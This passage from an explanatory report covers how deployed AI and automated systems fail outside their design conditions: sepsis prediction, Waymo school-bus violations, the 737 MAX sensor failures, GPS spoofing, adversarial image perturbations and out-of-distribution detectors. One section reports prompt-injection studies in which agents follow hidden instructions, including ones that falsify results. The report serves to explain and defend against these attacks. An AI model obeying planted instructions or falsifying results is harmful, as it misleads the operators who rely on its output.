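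Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. All four health systems had adjusted their copies, so the study cannot show how the new version performs without that step. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version by August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one.

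The same score still means different things at different hospitals. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 in Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would raise an alarm only in Michigan. A nurse who moved from Atlanta to Michigan and kept her old idea of a high score would overlook patients.

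The results also include a real case like the insulator example. The model distinguished septic patients from others better at MetroHealth (0.92) than in Oregon (0.85). Yet only 20% of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients in the analysis.

Leahy and colleagues point out that a system can also change its own environment. Sepsis alarms may prompt doctors to order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and the 2026 study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's apparent accuracy, though sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels.

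### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

From September 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, an ordinary situation in which American drivers must generally stop. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and schools in Atlanta recorded six. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects there were many more, because cities without enforcement cameras on their buses would not have recorded them.

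A software update, rather than unfamiliar surroundings, seems to have caused the first incidents. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The software had long included features that keep a car from getting in the way of buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The streets and buses were the same as in July, so an operator who checked only the surroundings would have found nothing wrong, even though the earlier test results no longer described the software on the road.

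Waymo updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. It told Axios that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025), but the violations continued. In December, Waymo collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers for tests (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, School Transportation News). This suggests that Waymo's engineers thought the appearance of particular buses might matter, which would mean some of the failures were due to covariate shift, though no published finding confirms this.

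At least one later failure involved a person. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

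On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had been adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the fix. That shows the fix was incomplete, but NHTSA has not published the total, and the period after the fix was probably much longer than the two months before it, so the rate of violations may still have fallen. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

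Two other recalls in 2026 concern road conditions that the cars handled badly. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car drive into standing water on faster roads, or enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits in the first case and restricted freeway driving in the second. The company set these limits for the whole fleet, and nobody in a driverless car could have imposed them. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, a halt during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

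### Whether more training data solves the problem

One reply is that such failures will become rare as datasets grow, because a system trained on every kind of weather, hospital and bus will meet little that is new to it. The progress on ImageNet-C and WILDS supports this view, and so does recent work on robots. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that the variety of places and objects in the training data mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. The company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained *π0.5*, a model that controls household robots, on data from a growing number of homes. With about 100 homes in the training data, it did nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained in the test homes.

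But some of the apparent gain comes from training data that already includes the supposedly unfamiliar conditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) examines CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and captions on the web. CLIP models recognise objects in drawings and paintings much better than networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs. When the researchers removed drawings, paintings and similar images from the web data and trained new models on the rest, much of that advantage disappeared. This may not matter to a user, since a model trained on drawings does work on drawings. But success on one unusual kind of input is weak evidence that the model will handle another kind that was missing from its training data.

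Large models can also retain shortcuts. *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared ten pathology foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to particular diagnostic tasks. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre a tissue image came from. Biological features outweighed the traces of the centre in only one model, and only slightly.

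Robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements, can be sensitive to changes that a person would hardly notice. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) varied seven factors in a simulated test, including lighting, camera angle and the robot's starting position. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%, with camera angle and starting position among the most damaging. The policies were trained on a narrow set of demonstrations for this test, which may have made them more sensitive, and newer policies may do better. Still, camera position is the kind of condition that the shuttle bus's developer left out of its table.

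Waymo's system had also driven extensively, passing 100 million miles by July 2025 and adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. The school-bus violations began about two months later, after a software release.

More data helps least with the other two kinds of shift. For 82% of the insulator detector's alarms to be correct on the new line, it would have to raise false alarms for about 0.2% of sound insulators instead of 5%. Better training might achieve that 25-fold improvement, but it would only offset the change in the rate of cracks. After a concept shift, old data can mislead the model. A model could learn both meanings of a nod if its training data included Bulgarians and its input revealed the country, but data collected before a rule changes will not contain the new rule.

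Larger training datasets probably make failures rarer but the remaining ones harder for an operator to foresee. The grid company could have asked whether the drone's summer training footage contained snow, and the manufacturer could have said no. If the drone had been trained on a billion images from the web, the answer would almost certainly have been yes, but the employee still wouldn't have known whether any of them showed a snow-covered greenhouse from above.

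## Faulty sensors and deceptive inputs

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the drone on a full year of footage, and the grid company's employee launches it on a clear morning in June. The place, season and weather all match the training data, but the drone can still come down on the greenhouse if its satellite receiver gives a position that is 80 metres off. Software acts on sensor readings, which can be false even when the surroundings satisfy every entry in the ODD.

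Some false readings come from faults. A sensor can drift, which means its readings move slowly away from the true value, much as the Patriot's clock did at Dhahran. Ice, dirt or an insect's nest can also block it. Complete failure is often the easiest fault to deal with, because software can detect a missing signal more easily than a plausible wrong number.

Other false readings are caused deliberately. An army may put out inflatable tanks, a vandal may alter a road sign with tape, a transmitter may imitate navigation satellites, or a web page may contain text meant to redirect the software agent that reads it. Engineers can estimate from past flights how often a probe ices up, and ice doesn't adapt to a better heater. But an attacker who finds one method blocked can look for another, so a low failure rate last year is weaker evidence about this year when the failures come from attacks.

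Faulty sensor readings and deceptive inputs can both look normal. A false position, for example, is still an ordinary pair of coordinates, so a statistical detector that flags unusual inputs may miss it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which together killed 346 people, each involved a false reading from a single sensor. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

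The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, says Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. It worked as follows:

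1. With the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted, MCAS compared the measured angle with a threshold that depended on speed.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS turned the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could turn it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS turned the stabilizer back.
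4. If the pilots used the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer, MCAS stopped. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Because the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, lowering the nose did not bring the measured angle below the threshold, so MCAS kept returning to the second step.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement at once, hold the nose up with the control column and then trim away the remaining force. Following guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it assumed they would respond within three seconds. In that time, according to KNKT, MCAS would move the stabilizer by 0.81 degrees. In the simulator, Boeing tested movements only up to 0.6 degrees, the limit in the original design, and never up to the later limit of 2.5 degrees.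 Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each one.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from 2019, explains that Boeing's tests moved the simulated stabilizer directly and did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause this movement. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with the other alarms that a false reading sets off, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that speed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four levels, so it did not have to carry out the more detailed analyses that would have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

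Airline pilots knew less than the test pilots. Their manuals and training contained no information about MCAS, according to findings listed by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020). Boeing relied on these pilots to recognise a "runaway stabilizer", an older fault with a memorised procedure that ends with the pilots using two switches to cut off the electric trim. But the course that moved pilots from the older 737 to the MAX did not cover that procedure again.

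In October 2018, mechanics replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. An earlier overhaul had left the replacement with a 21-degree error that tests failed to detect. The engineer who installed it did not record the test values, although the maintenance company's manual required it. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at take-off and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain then cut off the electric trim, and they flew the rest of the way by hand. The captain reported the speed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cut-off switches. A mechanic cleaned out the air-pressure lines and returned the aircraft to service.

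The next flight, Lion Air 610, took off on 29 October with a different crew. At the first activation, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered most of these movements but did not fully counter the last few. The recorder shows a force of 103 pounds on the control column near the end, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short time. All 189 people on board died.

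The aircraft already had the information that would have exposed the fault, since its flight recorder logged both sensors and showed a difference of about 21 degrees. Boeing's certified design included a message for this case, AOA DISAGREE, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the software error after the MAX had entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a later update. KNKT concludes that the earlier crew would most likely have reported the message if it had appeared, and that the matching repair procedure would have found the faulty sensor.

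On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to cut off the electric trim and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. The crew discussed the cut-off switches and, according to the flight data, used them. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before the impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

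The NTSB believes something, most likely a bird, broke off the sensor's vane. It complains that the Ethiopian final report left out the NTSB's evidence for this. The Ethiopian investigators also list MCAS's repeated response to a false angle reading as a probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

An environment check would not have stopped either flight, because both aircraft were doing what Boeing had built them for, carrying passengers from one airport to another. Boeing was in a much better position than the crews to prevent the accidents. KNKT counts 25 cases in 17 years of stick shakers activating on 737s during or soon after take-off, and says that Boeing should therefore have foreseen sensor failures. The Lion Air crew missed the runaway stabilizer. The previous crew had found it, but they had a third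 pilot in the cockpit who pointed out that the aircraft was diving, and they still took more than three minutes. The Ethiopian crew crashed despite having the warning that the Lion Air crew lacked.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Boeing changed MCAS so that it turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle reading, and can never push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The first change is a cross-check, and the other two limit the damage if the cross-check fails.

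A system with two sensors can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can stay off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A shuttle bus whose two speed sensors disagree can usually pull over. A drone above a motorway can do neither, so it needs a way to decide which reading to use. With three sensors, software can use the two that agree.

The benefit of redundant sensors depends on their failing independently. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors are wrong on only one flight in 10 billion. But if a shared cause, such as ice or a badly calibrated test bench, affects both on one flight in 10 million, double failures are about 1,000 times as common, and adding a third identical sensor would hardly help.

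Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had three probes for measuring airspeed, but all three flew through the same icy air. The NTSB compares the accident with the MAX crashes because the crew received a series of failure messages and could not quickly trace them to blocked probes. Engineers try to avoid shared causes of failure by combining sensors that work on different principles, such as a camera and a lidar. But one program may still process both signals, and a mistake in that program affects both.

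An adversary can also deliberately create a common cause of sensor failure. A decoy tank made of painted canvas might fool a camera but not a heat sensor, so the enemy puts a heater inside it. Each additional kind of sensor makes deception harder, but engineers cannot calculate the chance that two sensors fail together by multiplying their separate failure probabilities when the same adversary is trying to fool both.

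### Spoofed navigation signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. These signals travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error becomes a large error in distance. They are very faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A jammed receiver usually loses its position, which software can report, but a spoofed receiver may continue to show a false position with no sign of a fault.

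GPS interference is now routine in some regions. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. The two figures aren't comparable because one counts events and the other flights, and neither measures how many aircraft were in danger.

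More recent cases of interference have occurred outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach got on the radio during GPS interference late on 29 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, interference affected aviation in the Netherlands. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, considers a Russian ship the likely source in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026). In *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published the same month, GAO reports that attacks on radio links between aircraft and the ground have delayed flights and put safety at risk, and that the FAA needs to do more to prevent them.

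One defence against false satellite signals is to compare the satellite position with an independent estimate. An inertial navigation unit tracks position by measuring the aircraft's acceleration and rotation, so it needs no outside signal. But its small errors accumulate, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement to avoid constant false alarms. A sudden jump of five kilometres would stand out, but a false position that drifts from the true one slowly enough might stay within the tolerance.

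Authentication is another defence. The satellite adds a digital signature to its message, and the receiver uses it to confirm that the message came from the satellite and that nobody has altered it. Europe's Galileo system offers this to civilian users. The signature does not prove when the signal should have arrived, so somebody who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it later sends a valid signature with a false travel time. Authentication also does not protect against jamming or detect unintentional errors. If the Lion Air sensor had signed its readings, they would have passed authentication despite being 21 degrees too high.

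### Adversarial inputs

An attacker may be able to fool learned software without imitating anything. Small changes that a person would hardly notice in an image can alter the software's answer, because it combines a very large number of inputs.

Suppose a simple landing program multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight, either +0.001 or −0.001, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "safe to land". A photograph of the greenhouse roof scores −50, so the program correctly rejects it. Nobody could see the difference if every pixel changed by one brightness level out of 255. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 1 point. But if somebody brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others, every change raises the total. It rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 points, to +950, and the program accepts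 the roof.

Researchers describe this as a search for the worst case:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, f is the program, and L measures how wrong the program's answer is. The symbol δ stands for the whole set of changes, δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, which is one brightness level in the example. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes they often behave enough like one for the same effect to occur.

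An ordinary accuracy test measures average performance on a set of collected images. Suppose one in a trillion tiny variations of each photograph would fool the program. A test with a million photographs would almost certainly include none of them, so the developer could truthfully report an accuracy of 99% even though an attacker needs to find only one. Testing with random noise of the kind in ImageNet-C doesn't rule out such variations either, since in the landing example random changes move the score a thousand times less than deliberately chosen ones.

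The limit ε is a convenience for researchers, and real attackers don't have to stay within it. Someone who alters a road sign usually can't control individual pixels, and the alteration has to work from different distances and in different light. But it doesn't have to be invisible, because drivers pass signs with stickers on them every day without reporting them.

Developers can search for harmful changes and train the program on the results. For some programs, they can also prove that no change within ε will alter the answer for a particular image. Such a proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of change. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better search might find a harmful change.

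### Hostile text and software agents

A software agent receives its instructions as text and also reads text written by strangers. Suppose the grid company asks an agent to compare insulators from ten suppliers. One supplier's website might contain a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script an agent loads could carry such instructions.

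Measured success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on who is attacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and no model resisted every attempt. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns from experience. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded on the first attempt in 28.6% of cases and within ten attempts in 42.9%. Human attackers had averaged 1.0% on their first attempt. The automated attacker was much less successful against Claude Opus 4.5, the one exception among the nine models it attacked.

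A model's resistance to deceptive inputs depends just as much on the setting. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 handwritten attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while they carried out tasks in a web browser, although with 140 trials the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. When the same models worked as coding agents and the attack was hidden in a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads for a task, up to 100% of attempts succeeded. Saban suggests that developers had concentrated on the browser because attackers had. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was instead more vulnerable when using a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, whereas a single attempt on a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the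 time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

Newer models do much better in the settings their developers test. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test it includes, but it also describes the model as more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

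This is real progress, and for a company whose agent reads a few web pages a day the remaining risk may be small. But a 2% rate is more serious for an attack than for a fault. If a sensor fails on 2% of flights, the other 98% are unaffected, but an attacker who finds a sentence that works can put it on a thousand websites, where every agent of the same type might read it. Saban's results also suggest that a company whose agent writes code should not rely on a figure measured in a browser.

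Hostile text can corrupt the environment check itself. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models on industrial paperwork containing planted instructions, in tasks such as purchasing, quality inspection and maintenance planning. Of 3,000 injections, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Those meant to falsify the result succeeded most often, from 74% of the time in purchasing to 97% in maintenance planning. If the grid company used such a model to extract the drone's temperature limits from a supplier's file, someone who tampered with the file could change the limits that the employee checks against. Authenticating the file would help if an outsider had altered it, but not if the supplier's own staff had planted the text.

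### What a check before launch can reveal

On the June morning, the employee can confirm that she is at the right power line, that the sky is clear and that the drone has passed its self-test. She can also look up warnings of satellite interference in the area and compare the position on her screen with where she is standing. These checks take a few minutes and would catch some faults, but they would not reveal a transmitter that somebody switches on 20 minutes later. An attacker who knows her routine can wait until she has finished. A deceptive input may also pass every check of place and weather, because the place and weather are genuine.

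If the operator's duty ends at launch, the system's designer has to guard against sensor faults and deception during flight. The manufacturer can find out which single sensor could bring the drone down, add a cross-check, and decide what the drone should do when two readings disagree. It can also tell the grid company which deceptions it has tested the drone against, just as armed forces need to know how a weapon copes with enemy countermeasures. The list will be incomplete because attackers invent new methods, but a company that knows nobody has tested the drone against spoofing can decide not to fly it near a border where spoofing is common.

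During the flight, the employee can help only if she has a reliable second source of information and enough time to use it. If she can see the drone drifting off the line while the screen shows it on course, she can take over. If the drone is ten kilometres away and the screen is her only source, she is relying on the same false position as the drone.

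## How a system can check its own surroundings

The drone carries a clock, a thermometer and a satellite receiver, so its software can compare some of the day's conditions with fixed limits before the motors start. Engineers use statistical scores to judge whether a scene resembles the summer footage, because no instrument measures this. The scores cover far more conditions than the fixed limits do, but they also raise many more false alarms.

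### Limits that block activation

The simplest automatic check compares a few readings with stored limits and prevents the system from starting if any reading is out of range. The shuttle bus could stay in its depot if the sun has set, the air is colder than 3 °C or its position is off the mapped route (engineers call a boundary on a map a geofence). Similarly, the lane-keeping system in Eichenseer and colleagues' example may drive at up to 130 km/h, so a car could block it from being switched on at 135 km/h.

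A single cut-off causes trouble when a reading hovers around it. If the shuttle may drive at 3.0 °C but not at 2.9 °C, small fluctuations in the reading could stop and restart it several times in one trip. The developer can avoid this by requiring, say, 5 °C to begin a trip but ending one only below 3 °C.

A check of this kind might have helped at Dhahran. A little extra code could have displayed a warning after 20 hours, but only if somebody had calculated that limit. Stored limits also depend on accurate readings. If a spoofed signal shifts a drone's measured position by 80 metres, its geofences are off by 80 metres too.

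### Weather and visibility

Sensors often measure something related to the condition that matters rather than the condition itself. The shuttle's thermometer can read 4 °C while the bridge ahead is icy, because it measures the air around the shuttle. Visibility is harder to measure, since an empty camera image may mean fog or an empty road.

A system can check its surroundings against a map that shows which objects should be visible. Sun (2022), in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, compared the lane markings and landmarks that a vehicle detected with those on a detailed map. Sun then used a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities, to combine the evidence and estimate whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain (ODD).

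Suppose there is fog on 2% of the shuttle's trips. In fog, the camera fails to find a mapped road sign 150 metres ahead 90% of the time. In clear air it fails 5% of the time, perhaps because a lorry is in the way. A missing sign is 18 times as likely in fog, so one missing sign raises the odds of fog from 2:98 to 36:98, a probability of 27%. A second missing sign raises the probability to 87% if the two failures are independent. One lorry can hide both signs, so the developer should choose signs that are far apart.

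### Scores for unusual inputs

These checks cover only conditions somebody has listed. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to cover the rest. Most methods compute a score from the numbers inside a trained neural network without changing it, so a company can add a detector to a network it cannot retrain.

For an input x, a network that chooses among K answers first computes a raw score f_k(x) for each answer. The softmax function turns these raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The oldest common method, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, takes the largest probability and raises an alarm if it is low:

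maximum softmax = max over k of e^{f_k(x)} / (e^{f_1(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)}).

The probability a network assigns to its chosen answer is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it chose. The method still had some value, because when a real digit was paired with noise, the real digit scored higher about 90% of the time.

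Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the overall level of the raw scores:

energy = −log(e^{f_1(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)}).

The system raises an alarm when an image's energy is above a threshold. Suppose the drone's network gives a concrete pad raw scores of 10 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", and gives the snowy greenhouse 5 and −3. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 8 for both images, so both get a maximum softmax of 99.97%. Their energies are about −10 and −5, so a threshold of −7 would separate them. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images with softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99 and energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six test sets, one network missed an average of 51% of unusual images with softmax and 33% with the energy score.

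Distance-based scores use the features φ(x), a list of numbers that the network computes just before the raw scores. The most common one is the Mahalanobis distance (here squared):

distance = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

μ_c is the average feature list of the training examples in category c, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to departures in features that are usually stable. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a departure of 5 adds 25 to the distance for the first feature and 1 for the second.

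The distance score works well on some networks and badly on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that it missed 58.2% of the unusual images in one test with one network and 31.3% with another, although the first network was the better classifier. This was partly because the feature lists varied too much in overall size. Rescaling every list to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

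### Thresholds and measures of success

To turn a score into an alarm, the developer has to choose a threshold, usually with normal data alone. The drone's manufacturer could compute the energy of 2,000 summer images kept out of training, and set the threshold so that the 100 highest values trigger an alarm. That sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, as long as normal images in use resemble those 2,000. The manufacturer would still need pictures of snow to measure how often the detector catches it.

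Researchers usually report a detector's test result as FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, but they differ on which inputs count as positive. Often the positives are normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unusual inputs that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass. Other researchers count unusual inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise false alarms when the threshold catches 95% of unusual ones. Under either convention, an FPR95 of 5% means that the detector can catch 95% of unusual inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of normal ones.

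AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It works the same way here as in the X-ray and sepsis studies, with unusual and normal inputs in place of sick and healthy patients. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group is much more common than the other, as is usual in an environment check.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Benchmark results for detecting unusual images depend heavily on how much those images differ from the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "far" test sets, such as pictures of textures for a network that recognises objects, from "near" ones that resemble the training data. A method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 18% of images in a far set and 61% in a near one.

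In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder near set from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They collected 655 of its test photographs that are labelled with one of the 1,000 categories but show an object that belongs to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on a strong classifier. On 14 earlier test sets, the best detector for each set missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of the unusual images. On the new set, the best detector missed 65%.

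Better networks helped less on the new set than on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C. The best detector missed 80% of the new set's unusual images with ResNet-50 and 64% with DINOv3.

Models that compare images with text did better. The researchers gave one such model the 1,000 category names and about 19,600 names of similar things, suggested by a language model. The method flagged images that matched the second list better than the first, but it missed 51% of the images it should have flagged. When the researchers instead supplied the names of the 522 kinds of thing in the photographs, it missed 6%. The model could distinguish a barb from a ray once the researchers supplied the word "barb", but a developer can't supply a name for a condition that nobody has thought of.

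These results come from ordinary photographs and may not carry over to infrared images or tissue samples. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on such photographs, so it searches for new settings on each benchmark.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the drone has a detector that catches 95% of unusual images and raises false alarms for 5% of normal ones, which is much better than the near-set results above. Suppose also that one image in 1,000 is unusual. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are unusual and the detector catches 95 of them. Of the 99,900 normal images, it flags 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real.

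An operator could not tell this from the detector's AUROC, which is 99% if the scores of normal and unusual images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Unusual images caught | False alarms among normal images | Frequency of unusual images | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 58% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 49% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |

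The third row shows the same detector with a stricter threshold, again assuming bell curves. A larger share of its alarms are real, but it misses 42% of the unusual images instead of 5%. The last row uses the best result on Rozumnyi and colleagues' test set.

If the drone checks one image per second, the detector in the first row sends the employee an alarm about every 20 seconds. Only about one alarm in 54 is real, or one every 18 minutes. If she spent ten seconds on each alarm, they would take up half the flight. She will probably start dismissing them eventually, and 98% of the time she would be right. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the drone had warned her about the greenhouse, even though it had given her the same warning on every flight over a summer field.

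The manufacturer can reduce false alarms by requiring the detector to flag three images in a row before it raises an alarm. If errors on successive images were independent, only about one normal sequence in 8,000 would trigger an alarm. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so an error on one will often recur on the next, and the actual improvement would be smaller.

### What a detector cannot learn

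*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when more data can enable a method to detect unusual situations. Under the paper's definition, a method trained only on normal examples can learn detection for a set of possible situations if its error in each situation approaches the lowest achievable as the number of examples grows.

The first obstacle is overlap. Let α be the share of unusual inputs in use, R_in the error rate on normal inputs and R_out the error rate on unusual ones. The total error is

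R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out.

Suppose concrete and fresh snow can produce the same image of a pale, even patch. A detector that rejects the image will catch the snow but also wrongly reject concrete, so rejecting it is better only if snow is common. The summer footage would be the same whether snow is rare or common, so no method can work out the right choice from it. Fang and colleagues prove that, because of such overlaps, no method can learn detection for every possible combination of normal and unusual inputs.

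Even if normal and abnormal conditions never overlap, a system may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Suppose a drone's training flights took place at 14, 17 and 21 °C. These readings fit a drone whose normal range is 14 to 21 °C, but they also fit one that never flies at 16 °C. More flights would narrow the gaps between readings without closing them. Fang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, detection can remain unlearnable without overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves this under a weaker definition of learning and with no restriction on the type of detector.

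Garov and Chaudhuri also identify conditions under which detection can be learned. If every unusual input is more than some known distance from every normal one, a detector can accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unusual input, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal ones as it gets more examples. Detection can also be learned if normal and unusual inputs don't overlap and the probabilities of normal inputs, or of unusual ones, change smoothly from one input to the next.

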